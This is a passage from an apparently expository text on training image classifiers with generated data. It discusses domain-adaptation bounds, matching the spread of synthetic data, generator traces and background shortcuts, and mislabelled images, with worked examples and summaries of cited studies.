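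Pretrained generators can help even with images that look nothing like everyday photographs. He and colleagues' largest gain was on satellite images. Their learner started at 37.51% accuracy, so even crude aerial pictures of forests and rivers could improve it, and GLIDE could evidently generate those.

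## Why does the gain depend on similarity between source and target?

Pretrained generators helped a great deal with satellite photographs but often spoiled other specialised images, even though both kinds look unlike most pictures on the web. Whether a source is similar enough to the target depends on how we define similarity.

### Four kinds of similarity

A source and a target can share a label rule, so the same input would get the same label in both. They can share directions of variation, the ways examples differ from one another, such as viewing angle or size. They can contain the same classes. Or they can merely look alike, with similar colours, sharpness or drawing style.

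Source data can be similar to the target in one way and different in another. Pencil drawings of ships follow the same label rule as photographs but look quite different. Photographs that all show ships from the side look like the target photographs but don't vary in viewing angle. If the source collection labels hovercraft as aircraft and the target labels them as ships, the two may match in everything except the label rule.

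### A bound with three terms

The best-known theory of training on one distribution and testing on another comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Suppose a learner picks a yes-or-no classifier *h* from a set 𝓗, trains it on generated examples with distribution *G*, and uses it on the target *P*. Leaving out the uncertainty from finite samples, the bound is

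$$\mathrm{err}_P(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_G(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H}(P,G)+\lambda.$$

The first term is the classifier's error rate on generated examples. The second compares the inputs and ignores their labels:

$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,G)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{P}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_{G}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|.$$

Two classifiers from 𝓗 may disagree more often on the source distribution than on the target, or less often. The 𝓗Δ𝓗-divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers in 𝓗. Half of this divergence can't exceed the total variation distance, because total variation is computed over all sets of inputs and the divergence only over sets on which two such classifiers could disagree.

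The third term, λ, is the lowest value of err<sub>*P*</sub> + err<sub>*G*</sub> that any single classifier in 𝓗 can reach. It is large if the two label rules conflict, or if no classifier in 𝓗 is flexible enough to do well on both distributions.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier that reaches λ. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target differs from their rate on the generated data by at most half the divergence. On the generated data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

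*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that matching the inputs perfectly isn't enough. If generated and real images have the same distribution but the labels differ on 10% of them, every classifier gets either the generated or the real label wrong on each of those images, so λ is at least 0.10 even though the divergence is zero.

Ben-David and colleagues estimate how different the inputs are, without using labels, by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If its error rate is *e* on equal numbers of each, the estimate is 2(1 − 2*e*), which runs from 0 for a classifier that can only guess to 2 for one that is always right. Estimating λ is harder because it requires labelled target examples, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that someone with enough of those wouldn't need the source data.

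The bound can also be far higher than the actual error. The divergence is large for networks like Wang's ResNet-110, which could easily distinguish generated images from photographs, yet training on those images improved the ResNet's accuracy. Although a small divergence and a small λ together guarantee that training on the other data will work, it can also work when the divergence is large.

### Reviews of clothes and books

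Ben-David and colleagues also bounded the error after training on a mixture. Let *w* be the total weight of the *m* generated examples, *n* the number of real ones, and *C* the complexity of 𝓗, which is 1,601 for a linear classifier with 1,600 inputs. Up to constants and logarithms, the error beyond that of the best classifier in 𝓗 is at most

$$w\big(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}+\lambda\big)+\sqrt{C\left(\frac{(1-w)^2}{n}+\frac{w^2}{m}\right)}.$$

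The first part comes from dissimilarity and the second from having few examples. When the number of real examples, *n*, exceeds *C*/(½*d* + λ)², the best weight for the other data is zero, however much of it there is. Ben-David and colleagues chose values to resemble their experiment, which gave a threshold of about 3,130 real examples.

In the experiment, linear classifiers labelled Amazon reviews of clothing as positive or negative, and the extra training data were real reviews of other products, such as books, DVDs and kitchenware. Error was higher when the extra reviews were of a type that was easier to tell apart from clothing reviews. The bound was useless for predicting the error, since for books and DVDs the distance alone was higher than the 50% error of guessing. But the weight that minimised the bound gave a low error in every case. λ was small for this task because people praise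 books and coats in much the same words.

The threshold may be partly an artefact of the bound, in which the penalty for dissimilarity is proportional to *w*. In Jain and colleagues' formula, the bias is squared, so a small enough weight always helps a little. An experiment could hardly distinguish a best weight of zero from one too small to make a practical difference.

### An example with two directions

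The divergence treats all differences between inputs alike if a classifier could detect them. A small regression problem shows why some differences matter more than others.

Suppose each input is a pair of independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is a weighted sum of the two plus noise with variance 1. The learner fits the two weights by least squares. The expected squared error of each fitted weight is roughly 1 divided by the sum of its squared inputs over the training set. With 100 real points, each sum is about 100, so each weight has an expected squared error of about 0.01, and predictions have an expected squared error of about 0.02 beyond the noise.

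We now add generated points that follow the same label rule. They either vary like the real points or vary only in the first direction, with variance 2, so that the total variance is the same in both cases.

| Training data | Error from the two weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real points | 1/100 + 1/100 | 0.0200 |
| 100 more with matching spread | 1/200 + 1/200 | 0.0100 |
| 100 more that vary in one direction | 1/300 + 1/100 | 0.0133 |
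| Unlimited points that vary in one direction | 0 + 1/100 | 0.0100 |

The one-direction points have correct labels but contain no information about the second weight. Even an unlimited number of them does no better than 100 points with matching spread. If the generated points vary a little in the second direction, say with variance 0.1, enough of them will remove the error, but halving the error of the second weight takes 1,000 points instead of 100.

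### Why the spread matters and the average may not

Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, solved the same problem for linear regression with many directions. They assume that real and generated data follow the same linear rule with the same noise variance σ², and let their means and covariance matrices differ. (A covariance matrix records how much the data vary in each direction and which inputs vary together.)

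The result is simplest when both kinds of data vary along the same *p* directions. Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be the variance of the generated data divided by that of the target in direction *i*. With *N* examples in total, *m* of them generated, and more examples than directions,

$$\text{error}\;\approx\;\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{a_1r_i+a_2},$$

where the positive numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂ solve

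$$a_1+a_2=1-\frac pN,\qquad a_1+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^p\frac{a_1r_i}{a_1r_i+a_2}=\frac mN.$$

In the two-direction example, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are both close to ½. Points with matching spread have *r* = 1 in both directions, which gives 0.01, while the one-direction points have *r* = 2 and *r* = 0, which gives 0.0133.

The means don't appear in the formula. In one example, the real and generated data both have variance 1 in each of 600 independent directions, and the noise also has variance 1. Both means are 2√600, or about 49, units from zero, a length that Rezaei and colleagues use in their simulations. With 1,200 real and 1,200 generated examples, the error is 0.33 whichever way the generated mean points. If all 2,400 examples are generated, the error is 0.33 when the two means point the same way but 1.67 when they are at right angles.

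The real examples account for the difference. Each contains the target's average, so they determine the learner's predictions precisely along that direction, and most of the error comes from the other 599 directions. Without real examples, the learner relies on generated data that may hardly vary along the direction of the target's average, which leaves it with a poor estimate for a feature that is large in every test input. The result for mixtures therefore requires enough real examples relative to generated ones.

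Rezaei and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total amount of variation relative to the target, the best generated data have the same *r* in every direction, which means they match the target's proportions. When there are more directions than examples, they prove this only for a target that varies equally in every direction. A larger spread also lowers the error. In the small example, doubling the variance in both directions would give an error of 1/300 + 1/300, or 0.0067. Increasing the spread is safe only while the linear rule holds for the more extreme inputs.

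The claim that the average doesn't matter is also narrower than it may seem, because the theory treats each class separately and ignores how classes interact. A generator that makes every picture slightly too blue shifts the average without changing what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The average also shifts if the generated cats look rather like dogs, but this in effect changes the label rule, which the theory assumes stays fixed.

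### When the label rule differs

Suppose the generated points in the small example have the same spread as the real points, but the first weight in their label rule is too high by 0.2. After training on 100 real and 100 generated points, the learner's first weight is too high by about 0.1. This adds 0.01 to the error, which cancels the gain. With 10,000 points of each kind, the sampling error falls to 0.0001, but the extra 0.01 remains. The 10,000 real points alone would give an error of 0.0002.

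Dohmatob and colleagues' formula for strong model collapse has the same floor. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) shows that the floor also appears when the learner goes through the examples once, in random order, and updates its weights after each one. If only the order changes, so that all the generated examples come before the real ones, the floor disappears and the error goes to zero as both sets grow. This is because the generated data then affect only the starting point for training on real data.

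Generated data can still help in this arrangement by providing a better starting point. Suppose a model has a single weight whose true value is 1, and training normally starts at 0. If the generated data follow a rule with weight 1.2, pretraining on enough of them reduces the initial error from 1 to 0.2. Training on the real examples then shrinks the remaining error by the same factor from either starting point. If the generated rule has weight 2.5, the initial error rises to 1.5, so starting from 0 is better.

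Li and Zou prove that, in linear regression, training on generated data first helps if and only if it reduces the expected squared error of the starting point, with the error in each direction weighted by how much of it would remain after training on real data. A difference in the label rule is therefore less harmful when real examples come last and there are enough of them to correct it. In large networks, the effect of the first examples may not fade in the same way.

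### Selecting images by their spread

Rezaei and colleagues tested whether their result is useful for real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on 200 CIFAR-10 photographs per class, plus 800 generated images per class selected from a pool of 10,000. Their selection method, covariance matching, converts the images to features with CLIP. It then selects generated images one at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the covariance of the selected set closest to that of the real photographs.

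They compared it with several other selection methods. One takes the images closest to the average of the real photographs. K-means divides the pool into 800 groups of similar images and takes one from each. DS3 divides the pool into 200 groups, keeps the group nearest to each real photograph, and draws images at random from the groups it kept.

They also used three pools. The first came from five versions of a GAN, each restricted to a narrow range of its output, and the second came from three text-to-image models. In the third, 8,000 of the 10,000 images per class came from two artificial generators that each produced essentially one picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent over ten runs, with standard deviations of roughly one to three points.

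| Added images | Restricted GANs | Text-to-image models | Mostly repeated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Random | 49.4 | 51.3 | 50.3 |
| Closest to the real average | 50.0 | 53.5 | 45.3 |
| K-means | 50.7 | 51.6 | 60.2 |
| DS3 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| Covariance matching | 54.0 | 54.5 | 59.0 |
| Real photographs instead | 61.1 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

Covariance matching is the only method that is first or close to first in every column. In the first column, it also won with a ViT or Swin-T learner, and with a learner pretrained on ImageNet. It sometimes lost elsewhere: DS3 was slightly ahead with the text-to-image pool when the learner also imitated a larger network, and on ImageNet-100 with text-to-image models, covariance matching scored 53.1%, while choosing the images closest to the real average scored 54.0%.

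On microscope pictures of cells, with 30 real images per class, it raised accuracy from 86.8% to 90.0%. DS3 reached 89.7%, and this 0.3-point gap was smaller than the spread between runs.

Choosing the images closest to the real average worked badly with the third pool because one of the artificial generators produced an image near that average, and the method kept selecting it. This confirms that a set needs variety as well as typical images. However, the method reduces the spread while it corrects the average, so this isn't a clean test of the claim about averages. A clean test would shift the average of the generated images without changing their spread, and Rezaei and colleagues did this only with simulated data.

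Their measurements suggest that the gain comes more from variety than from the quality of individual images. With the restricted GANs, sets chosen by covariance matching and sets chosen at random had almost the same precision (the share of generated images that look realistic), at 0.78 and 0.77. Recall (the share of real variety that the set covers) was 0.50 with covariance matching and 0.44 with random selection.

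This may be compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding that variety within a class hardly mattered. Fan and colleagues compared different classes, some of which the generator drew wrongly, while Rezaei and colleagues kept the classes fixed and compared different selections from the same pool of images. Variety may matter mainly once the generated images match their labels.

### Scoring outside datasets

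Before large pretrained generators were common, people had to choose the outside data themselves. *Effective Data Augmentation with Multi-Domain Learning GANs* (Yamaguchi, Kanai and Eda, 2020) proposed a score for choosing it. The paper's method, Domain Fusion, trains one GAN on a small target dataset and an outside dataset together, then generates images only of the target's classes. The two datasets have separate class labels, and only what the shared network learns about drawing images in general transfers between them.

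The score multiplies two numbers:

$$\text{score}=\mathrm{FID}(\text{target},\text{outside})\times\text{average similarity within the outside set}.$$

The first factor measures relevance. The second uses MS-SSIM, which measures how similar two pictures are in structure, and averages it over pairs of pictures in the outside set, so a varied set gets a low value. A low score is better.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tried seven outside datasets with three targets: CIFAR-100, aircraft models and indoor scenes. Each target had 5,000 images, 1,000 of them for validation. The correlation between score and accuracy was −0.99 for CIFAR-100 and −0.80 for each of the other two. Pascal-VOC, a varied set of everyday objects, had the best score for all three targets. On CIFAR-100, using it raised accuracy from 27.2% to 28.9%, while a GAN trained on the target alone lowered accuracy to 26.5%. Without the final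 method's step of filtering out poor images, Pascal-VOC gave 28.3% and a set of faces, the worst choice, gave 25.5%.

A correlation over seven datasets is weak evidence, and this one is better evidence for the importance of variety than of relevance. Pascal-VOC ranked first for all three targets, and flowers, house numbers and faces took the last three places in the same order each time. Only the middle of the ranking depended on the target, with photographs of cars moving up to second place for aircraft, for example. Some outside datasets may be better for training a GAN, whatever the target. The effect was also small compared with ordinary augmentation, which reached 30.7% on CIFAR-100 by itself and 32.1% with the generated images added.

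### Practising for a different test

A more recent experiment, *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026), separates the effect of similarity between source and target from the effect of the generator's knowledge. BAGEL-7B, which can answer questions about images and also produce images, is both the generator and the learner. For each unlabelled question in a benchmark, it writes similar questions with answers and generates images to match. Kaya and colleagues then fine-tune the model on these examples.

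The researchers trained the model on practice material for one benchmark and tested it on another, for 50 pairs of benchmarks. In half the pairs, both benchmarks came from the same domain, such as answering questions about photographs or reading documents and charts, and in the other half they came from different domains. Both halves used the same 14 benchmarks as sources. The table gives the average improvement relative to the original model's score.

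| Practice material made for | Average gain |
|---|---|
| A benchmark in another domain | 0.5% |
| Another benchmark in the same domain | 4.3% |
| The test benchmark itself | 6.4% |

The same model generated all the practice material, so no source added knowledge that the others lacked. The differences must come from how well the material fits the test, or from the tests themselves. The tests could matter because the two halves used different targets. Every source tried on OK-VQA, a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge, improved the score by 9.6% to 36.0%, while no source changed scores on a document benchmark much. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of the targets could affect the comparison.

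Individual pairs of source and target often depart from the averages. Practice for VizWiz, which contains questions asked by blind people about their own photographs, lowered the score on the Chinese version of MM-Bench by 10.4%. The answer formats may conflict, since "unanswerable" is sometimes correct in VizWiz, while in MM-Bench the model must choose from a list. Kaya and colleagues don't test this explanation. Practice for OK-VQA, however, improved the VizWiz score by 16.9%, more than the roughly 13% from practice made for VizWiz itself. Practice for the English and Chinese versions of MM-Bench was interchangeable, although the text looks completely different.

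The average score rose most, by 4.4%, when the model generated both new images and new questions. It rose by 1.6% when the model kept each original question and generated a new image, and fell by 2.1% when it kept each original image and generated only new questions. Staying as close as possible to the test questions was therefore not the best approach. Each run requested the same number of practice examples, but the number that passed the checks may have differed.

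### When the inputs need not match

So far, better-matched inputs have usually helped, but *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (Xu, Sun and Cheng, 2023) proves that under certain conditions the match doesn't matter. The paper examines when a classifier trained only on generated data is as accurate on real data as one trained on real data.

In one of their examples, inputs lie between −1 and 1. Positive inputs belong to class A with probability 80%, and negative ones with probability 20%. Suppose that 90% of real inputs are positive but only 10% of generated ones are. The total variation distance between the two input distributions is then 0.8. But the best classifier for both predicts A for positive inputs and B for negative ones, and it is wrong 20% of the time on either distribution. With enough data, a learner would find this classifier from either set.

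Their general bound on the loss of accuracy, assuming unlimited data, is

$$2D+4\Lambda\,\|\tilde\eta-\eta\|+4\Upsilon.$$

*D* measures the difference between the real and generated inputs, but only through two functions that depend on the learner. Λ measures how often the learner's best classifier differs from the best possible one. The function η gives the probability of each label for real inputs, and η̃ does the same for generated inputs. Υ is zero if the same label is more likely under both functions.

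All three terms are zero if the learner can represent the best possible classifier and the more likely label for each input is the same in the source and the target, regardless of how the generated inputs are distributed. This holds even if 30% of the generated labels are wrong, as long as the correct label is still the more common one for every input.

Correctly labelled generated data can still cause errors on the target if its inputs differ from the target's and the learner cannot represent the true rule. Suppose the rule is *y* = *x*², the target inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the generated inputs lie between 1 and 2. A learner that fits a straight line finds a slope of 1 on the target inputs and 3 on the generated ones. At *x* = 0.5, the line fitted to the generated data is too low by about 0.9. A learner that fits a quadratic curve recovers the rule from either set.

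The theorem also assumes that generated inputs occur in every region where target inputs occur. If a region has no generated inputs, a flexible classifier can predict anything there without raising its error on generated data. When data is limited, the number of generated examples in each region also matters. In the example with 90% and 10%, most target inputs lie in a region that contains only a tenth of the generated examples.

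Xu and colleagues' own simulations show that similarity still matters in practice. They drew data with four features from a known distribution, trained four kinds of generator on it, and then trained a linear classifier and a small decision tree on each generator's output. Usefulness closely tracked similarity to the real data across the four generators, and the one with the most similar output was the most useful. A linear boundary was correct for these data, so the differences for the linear classifier probably came from errors in the label rule the generators had learned.

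The theorem is consistent with Rezaei and colleagues' result. Their linear learner can also represent the true rule, so unlimited generated data would remove its error as long as the data vary at least a little in every direction. A poor match in spread means the learner needs more data, as in the two-direction example, where 1,000 points were only as useful as 100.

### Which similarities predict a gain

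Whether the source and target share the same rule for assigning labels has the strongest support as a predictor of the gain, because when all the data are mixed, adding examples doesn't repair a conflict between the rules. Geng and colleagues' generated airliners with misplaced engines are an example of such a conflict, since the images no longer match their labels. This similarity is also the hardest to verify, because comparing unlabelled images can't reveal it and the only direct check requires labelled examples from the target.

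Matching directions of variation come next. They matter most when data are limited or the learner is too simple for the true rule, and we can check them without new labels by comparing features class by class. The choice of features seems to matter little, since covariance matching gave similar results when Rezaei and colleagues replaced CLIP with the DINOv2 network. However, the real training set is the wrong thing to match if the target varies in ways that set doesn't show. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026), a review, says that augmentation can help with such targets but depends heavily on prior knowledge of which variations are meaningful. It adds that no recognised statistical framework is known for the conditions under which this works.

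The source and target don't need to share classes for the extra data to help. Domain Fusion's outside datasets had their own classes, and Jain and colleagues lowered the error on CIFAR-10 by adding CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with it. In both cases the network learned about images in general from the extra data, so these results are weak evidence about examples that carry the target's own labels.

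Surface similarity is the weakest of the four predictors. Muse's images trained better classifiers for drawings than ImageNet's photographs did, and English practice questions worked as well as Chinese ones on a Chinese test. FID gives weight to surface similarity because its first term measures the distance between average features. That difference drops out of Rezaei and colleagues' formula for mixed data, which suggests paying more attention to FID's second term, which compares covariances, when generated images will be added to a reasonable number of real ones. Both terms matter when generated images replace the real ones entirely.

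## How does a dissimilar source cause overfitting?

Suppose a learner scores 98% on its training images, many of which came from a generator, and 80% on real test images. Two different failures can produce this gap, which most people would call overfitting. The learner may have fitted accidental features of a small or repetitive set of samples, or it may have accurately learned a generator distribution that doesn't match the target. The usual remedy of adding training data may therefore not help if the new images come from the same generator.

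### Telling the two failures apart

For example, suppose a learner estimates the mean of real data by averaging *m* generated draws. Real and generated draws both have variance 1, but their means differ by 0.5. The expected squared distance from the estimate is 1 − 1/*m* for the training draws, 1 + 1/*m* for new draws from the same generator, and 1 + 1/*m* + 0.25 for real draws.

| Generated draws | Loss on training draws | Loss on new generated draws | Loss on real draws |
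|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 1.100 | 1.350 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.001 | 1.251 |

The gap between training draws and new generated draws arises because the learner fits accidental features of its training sample, and it almost disappears with 1,000 draws. The gap between new generated draws and real ones comes from the wrong distribution, so it stays at 0.25 however many draws the learner gets. In practice, we can measure the two gaps separately by testing the learner on real images and on generated images kept out of training. The classifier trained on pictures from Qwen's image model scored 97.9% on new Qwen pictures and 9.9% on real ones, so its failure on real pictures comes almost entirely from the wrong distribution.

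The loss curves usually differ too. When a model fits accidental details of its training images, its loss on real validation images tends to fall and then rise while the training loss keeps falling, so stopping early helps. When the generated images come from the wrong distribution, the loss on new generated images falls along with the training loss, but the loss on real validation images levels off at a higher value.

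Testing the learner on newly generated samples can miss overfitting to the source photographs. A generator fitted to 50 photographs may reproduce their accidental features in every batch, so the learner does well on both old and new samples. Only real images can reveal this problem, preferably in two sets, one from the place where the source photographs came from and one from the target. If the learner does well on the first set and badly on the second, the source itself is the problem.

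In *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2024), Wang, Schmedding and Huber trained the same ResNet-50 separately on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and on 45,000 images from each of two generators, the diffusion-based LSGM and the GAN StyleGAN-XL. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on all three training sets. A classifier is tested on images it was trained on only where the row and column match.

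| Trained on | Photographs | LSGM images | StyleGAN-XL images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 96.34 | 93.54 | 98.68 |
| LSGM images | 85.76 | 97.71 | 99.11 |
| StyleGAN-XL images | 78.90 | 91.14 | 99.82 |

The classifier trained on photographs did well on generated images, but those trained on generated images did not do well on photographs. Memorisation can't explain this, since the classifier trained on LSGM's images correctly labelled 99.11% of StyleGAN-XL's images without having seen them. Training accuracy also rose faster on generated images in the first 25 epochs, which suggests they were easier to classify. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues kept only generated images that another classifier labelled with more than 80% confidence, which removes many of the hard ones.

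*GenDataAgent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared training and validation accuracy for a classifier of cat and dog breeds. With a fixed set of generated images, the classifier's accuracy was about the same on real and generated training images but quite different on validation images. When Li and colleagues generated new images during training, accuracy on those images was lower and close to validation accuracy. They conclude that the classifier had overfitted the fixed set. That is plausible, but their method deliberately generates images that are hard for the classifier, which would lower accuracy on them anyway. Testing the first classifier on new images from the generator that made the fixed set would have shown whether it had overfitted.

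### Traces of the generator

Most generators leave traces, such as a slightly odd texture, that a network can detect even when people can't. A trace becomes a shortcut if it predicts the label in training.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 ships, of which 900 are real photographs, and 1,000 hovercraft, of which 900 are generated. A learner can label 90% of the training images correctly by calling those with a trace of the generator hovercraft and the rest ships. Real test images have no trace, so the learner would call them all ships and be right half the time on a balanced test. People create this situation whenever they generate images only for the rare classes. If every class has the same share of generated images, a trace common to all of them does not help predict the label.

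*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case. The learner is trained on classes in groups, and when a new group arrives, generated images replace the photographs of all earlier classes, so only the newest classes have real training images. When tested on real photographs of older classes, the learner assigned them to the newest group. The paper attributes this to the use of a single frozen generator, which adds much the same trace to the features of every class and so makes it easy to learn to tell real images from generated ones. It supports this explanation with a derivation from how the generator works, which isn't a strict proof.

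Training on generated images can improve classification even when a network can easily tell them from photographs, as it did in the closed-set experiments.

One remedy is to penalise the learner for treating real and generated images differently. Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, group all the images into clusters of similar ones and minimise

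$$\lambda F(S)+F(G)+\lambda_1\,\bar d(S,G)+\lambda_2\,\bar r(G).$$

*F* is the classification loss on the real images *S* or the generated images *G*. The third term is the average distance between the learner's predictions for a real and a generated image in the same cluster, and the fourth is the same for two generated images. A learner that used the trace to choose a class would make different predictions for real and generated images in the same cluster, which would increase the third term.

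The loss comes from a bound they prove. Error on real data is at most the loss on generated data plus these distances and some other terms, including one for the limited number of samples. This implies that real and generated images can be far apart as long as the learner treats them alike in its predictions.

The method was tested by fine-tuning CLIP on ten datasets, with 16 real and 500 generated images per class. Real images alone gave an average accuracy of 84.2%. DataDream, an earlier method that fine-tunes the generator on the few real images, gave 86.3%, and the new method gave 87.0%. Removing the two penalties, which was tested on four of the datasets, lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Most of the improvement over real images therefore came from the generated images rather than the penalties. The 87.0% also comes from a single random seed, while the other methods had three. When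 a cluster contains more than one class, the clustering penalty pulls together predictions that should differ. Using about twice as many clusters as classes worked best.

### Backgrounds and positions from one site

A learner can also pick up a shortcut from the place where the source images were made. A drone making an emergency landing needs to know whether there are people below. Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues (*Filling the Gaps*, 2024) trained a network to find people in aerial photographs taken at altitudes of 4 to 70 metres. They tested it on photographs taken at 70 to 103 metres from the same dataset, which shows similar scenes of a grassy park.

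The extra training images were of three kinds, none made with a learned generator. For the first, low-altitude photographs were shrunk until the people were as small as they look from higher up, then cut at random positions, and up to four pieces were joined into one picture. For the second, 52 cut-out people were pasted onto other aerial photographs. For the third, virtual people and landscapes were rendered in a game engine.

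Rüter and colleagues measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. At the higher altitudes, the score was 0.27 without extra images. Adding the recombined photographs raised it to 0.44, while the other two kinds made little difference or lowered it slightly. They then trained detectors on each kind of extra image alone and tested them on 60 images from Heridal, a collection of aerial photographs of forests, parks and snowy landscapes. In this test, the pasted people did best, the rendered scenes scored slightly lower, and the recombined photographs did worst, with half the score of the pasted people.

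Rüter and colleagues suggest that the recombined photographs show people in much the same positions as the test photographs from the park, so the detector may have learned where people tend to be as well as what they look like. They point out that this is overfitting only if the drone will fly elsewhere.

Two things complicate the reversal. The second test changed the training set as well as the location, since the detectors were no longer trained on the original photographs. The images with pasted people also had an advantage, because some of their backgrounds came from Heridal itself. The rendered scenes had no such advantage and still beat the recombined photographs, so their result is better evidence that the recombined photographs were too closely tied to one park.

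If we know which parts of an image are background, we can teach the learner to ignore them. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, start from ALIA, a method that uses a text prompt to change the surroundings of an object in a real photograph. They compare the picture before and after the edit and make a mask *M* that is 1 where little changed, which should be the object, and 0 elsewhere. With *f<sub>y</sub>* for the learner's score for the correct class, they add the penalty

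$$\big\|(1-M)\odot\nabla_x f_y(x)\big\|^2.$$

The gradient ∇<sub>*x*</sub>*f<sub>y</sub>* shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and multiplying by 1 − *M* keeps only the edited pixels. In a linear classifier, the gradient at a pixel is that pixel's weight, so the penalty shrinks the weights on the background but not those on the object.

| Dataset | Real images | ALIA | ALIA with the penalty |
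|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.2 | 71.4 | 80.7 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 75.0 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| CUB (bird species) | 70.8 | 71.7 | 72.0 |

The gain is largest on Waterbirds, whose designers deliberately linked each kind of bird to a kind of background. On the other two datasets it is under one point. Nagano and colleagues also tested whether the mask itself mattered, using a related task of locating birds. The score was 62.3 without the penalty, 60.5 with a random mask, 61.1 when the penalty covered the whole image, and 65.1 with the correct mask. The improvement therefore comes from knowing the origin of each region. The method relies on the edit leaving the object unchanged. If the generator redraws a bird's wing, the mask trains the learner to ignore the wing, although growing or shrinking the object region by 30% reduced performance by less than one point.

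### Rare cases that the generator leaves out

Wang and colleagues attribute the one-way gap in their table mainly to missing content. The classifier trained on photographs had a loss close to zero on most generated images and above 1 on only a few. Classifiers trained on generated images had high losses on many more photographs. Distorted images would have raised the loss of the classifier trained on photographs, so they infer that the generators draw common cases well but rarely or never produce unusual ones, such as a car in the sea.

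This evidence is indirect, since nobody counted the cars, and the confidence filter may have removed some of the unusual images. In earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, David Bau and colleagues found more direct evidence. They compared photographs of scenes with a GAN's reconstructions and found that the GAN tended to leave out difficult parts such as large human figures.

A generator's omissions hurt the classifier even when all the real images stay in the training set. If 1% of the real images show cars in unusual places and the generator never produces such images, adding nine generated images per real one reduces their share to 0.1%. Mistakes on them then barely affect the training loss. The generator can also omit whole compositions. Geng and colleagues speculate that their heavily damaged aircraft photographs trained better classifiers than generated images because the damaged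 photographs kept the overall composition of real ones.

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Real Guidance, compares the update that the real images call for, *g<sub>R</sub>*, with the one that the generated images call for, *g<sub>G</sub>*. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g_G' = g_G-\frac{g_G\cdot g_R}{\|g_R\|^2}\,g_R.$$

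For example, if the real images give a step of (1, 0) and the generated images give (−1, 2), the corrected step is (0, 2). The learner can still learn from the generated images in directions where the real images produce no step. The second remedy, Pretrained Guidance, keeps the distances between images in the learner's features similar to those in a frozen network trained on ImageNet, so that the features don't narrow to what the generated images require.

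On a subset of CUB with images from a GAN, real images alone gave 43.15% and adding the generated ones gave 52.94%. Real Guidance raised this to 59.39%, and both remedies together raised it to 60.17%. On flowers, the corresponding figures were 52.12%, 60.54%, 64.57% and 66.24%. Wang and colleagues tuned their own settings for each dataset but left the rival methods at their defaults, which favours their method. Both remedies limit how far the generated images can pull the learner away from the few real examples of the missing cases, but neither supplies those cases.

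### Images with the wrong label

Mislabelled training images can cause two kinds of failure, depending on whether the errors are random or systematic. A flexible network memorises random errors individually, but more data helps it learn the correct labels despite them. Systematic errors teach the network a false rule, and more images with the same error reinforce it. For example, if a generator produces a butterfly every time it is asked for a papillon, a dog breed, the network learns to label butterflies as papillons.

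*Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) describes two problems with prompts that contain only the class name. The name may be ambiguous, and the generator tends to produce images in its own visual style. To address both, the paper proposes giving the generator a randomly chosen real training image of the class along with the name. This needs no fine-tuning, but it needs at least one correctly labelled photograph.

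Generated images can have more reliable labels than real ones. Real datasets from the web contain many labelling errors, while a generated image of an ordinary object, such as a cat, nearly always matches its label. *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* (2025) uses generated images as reference points to correct the labels of real images, then trains only on the corrected real images. This takes advantage of the reliable labels without training on the generated images, which have limited variety.

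### Images that are too easy: wounds and welds

Correct labels and realistic detail are still not enough to improve generalisation if the learner already classifies the images easily. This is the main finding of Zhang and colleagues, whose photographs of simulated injuries appeared earlier as an example where conventional augmentation performed comparably to generators.

The photographs were for a robot that assesses casualties after a disaster. They show actors and dummies with make-up wounds, in varying light and from different angles. About four hours of work yielded only 8 to 16 usable pictures, while each locally run generator could produce at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 GPU-hours. The five tasks were to detect severe bleeding, head wounds and torso wounds, and to classify arms and legs as unhurt, wounded or amputated. Zhang and colleagues enlarged every training set to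 2,000 images per class and measured macro-recall, the share of each class's cases that the learner finds, averaged over the classes.

Three of the seven image generation methods tested start from a real photograph and vary it. Img2Img adds noise to the photograph and removes it again, IP-Adapter uses the photograph's features as a prompt, and the third method combines Img2Img with DreamBooth, which teaches a diffusion model a new concept from a few pictures. The other four methods generate new images from scratch, using StyleGAN2, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth alone, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5, which was not trained on the photographs.

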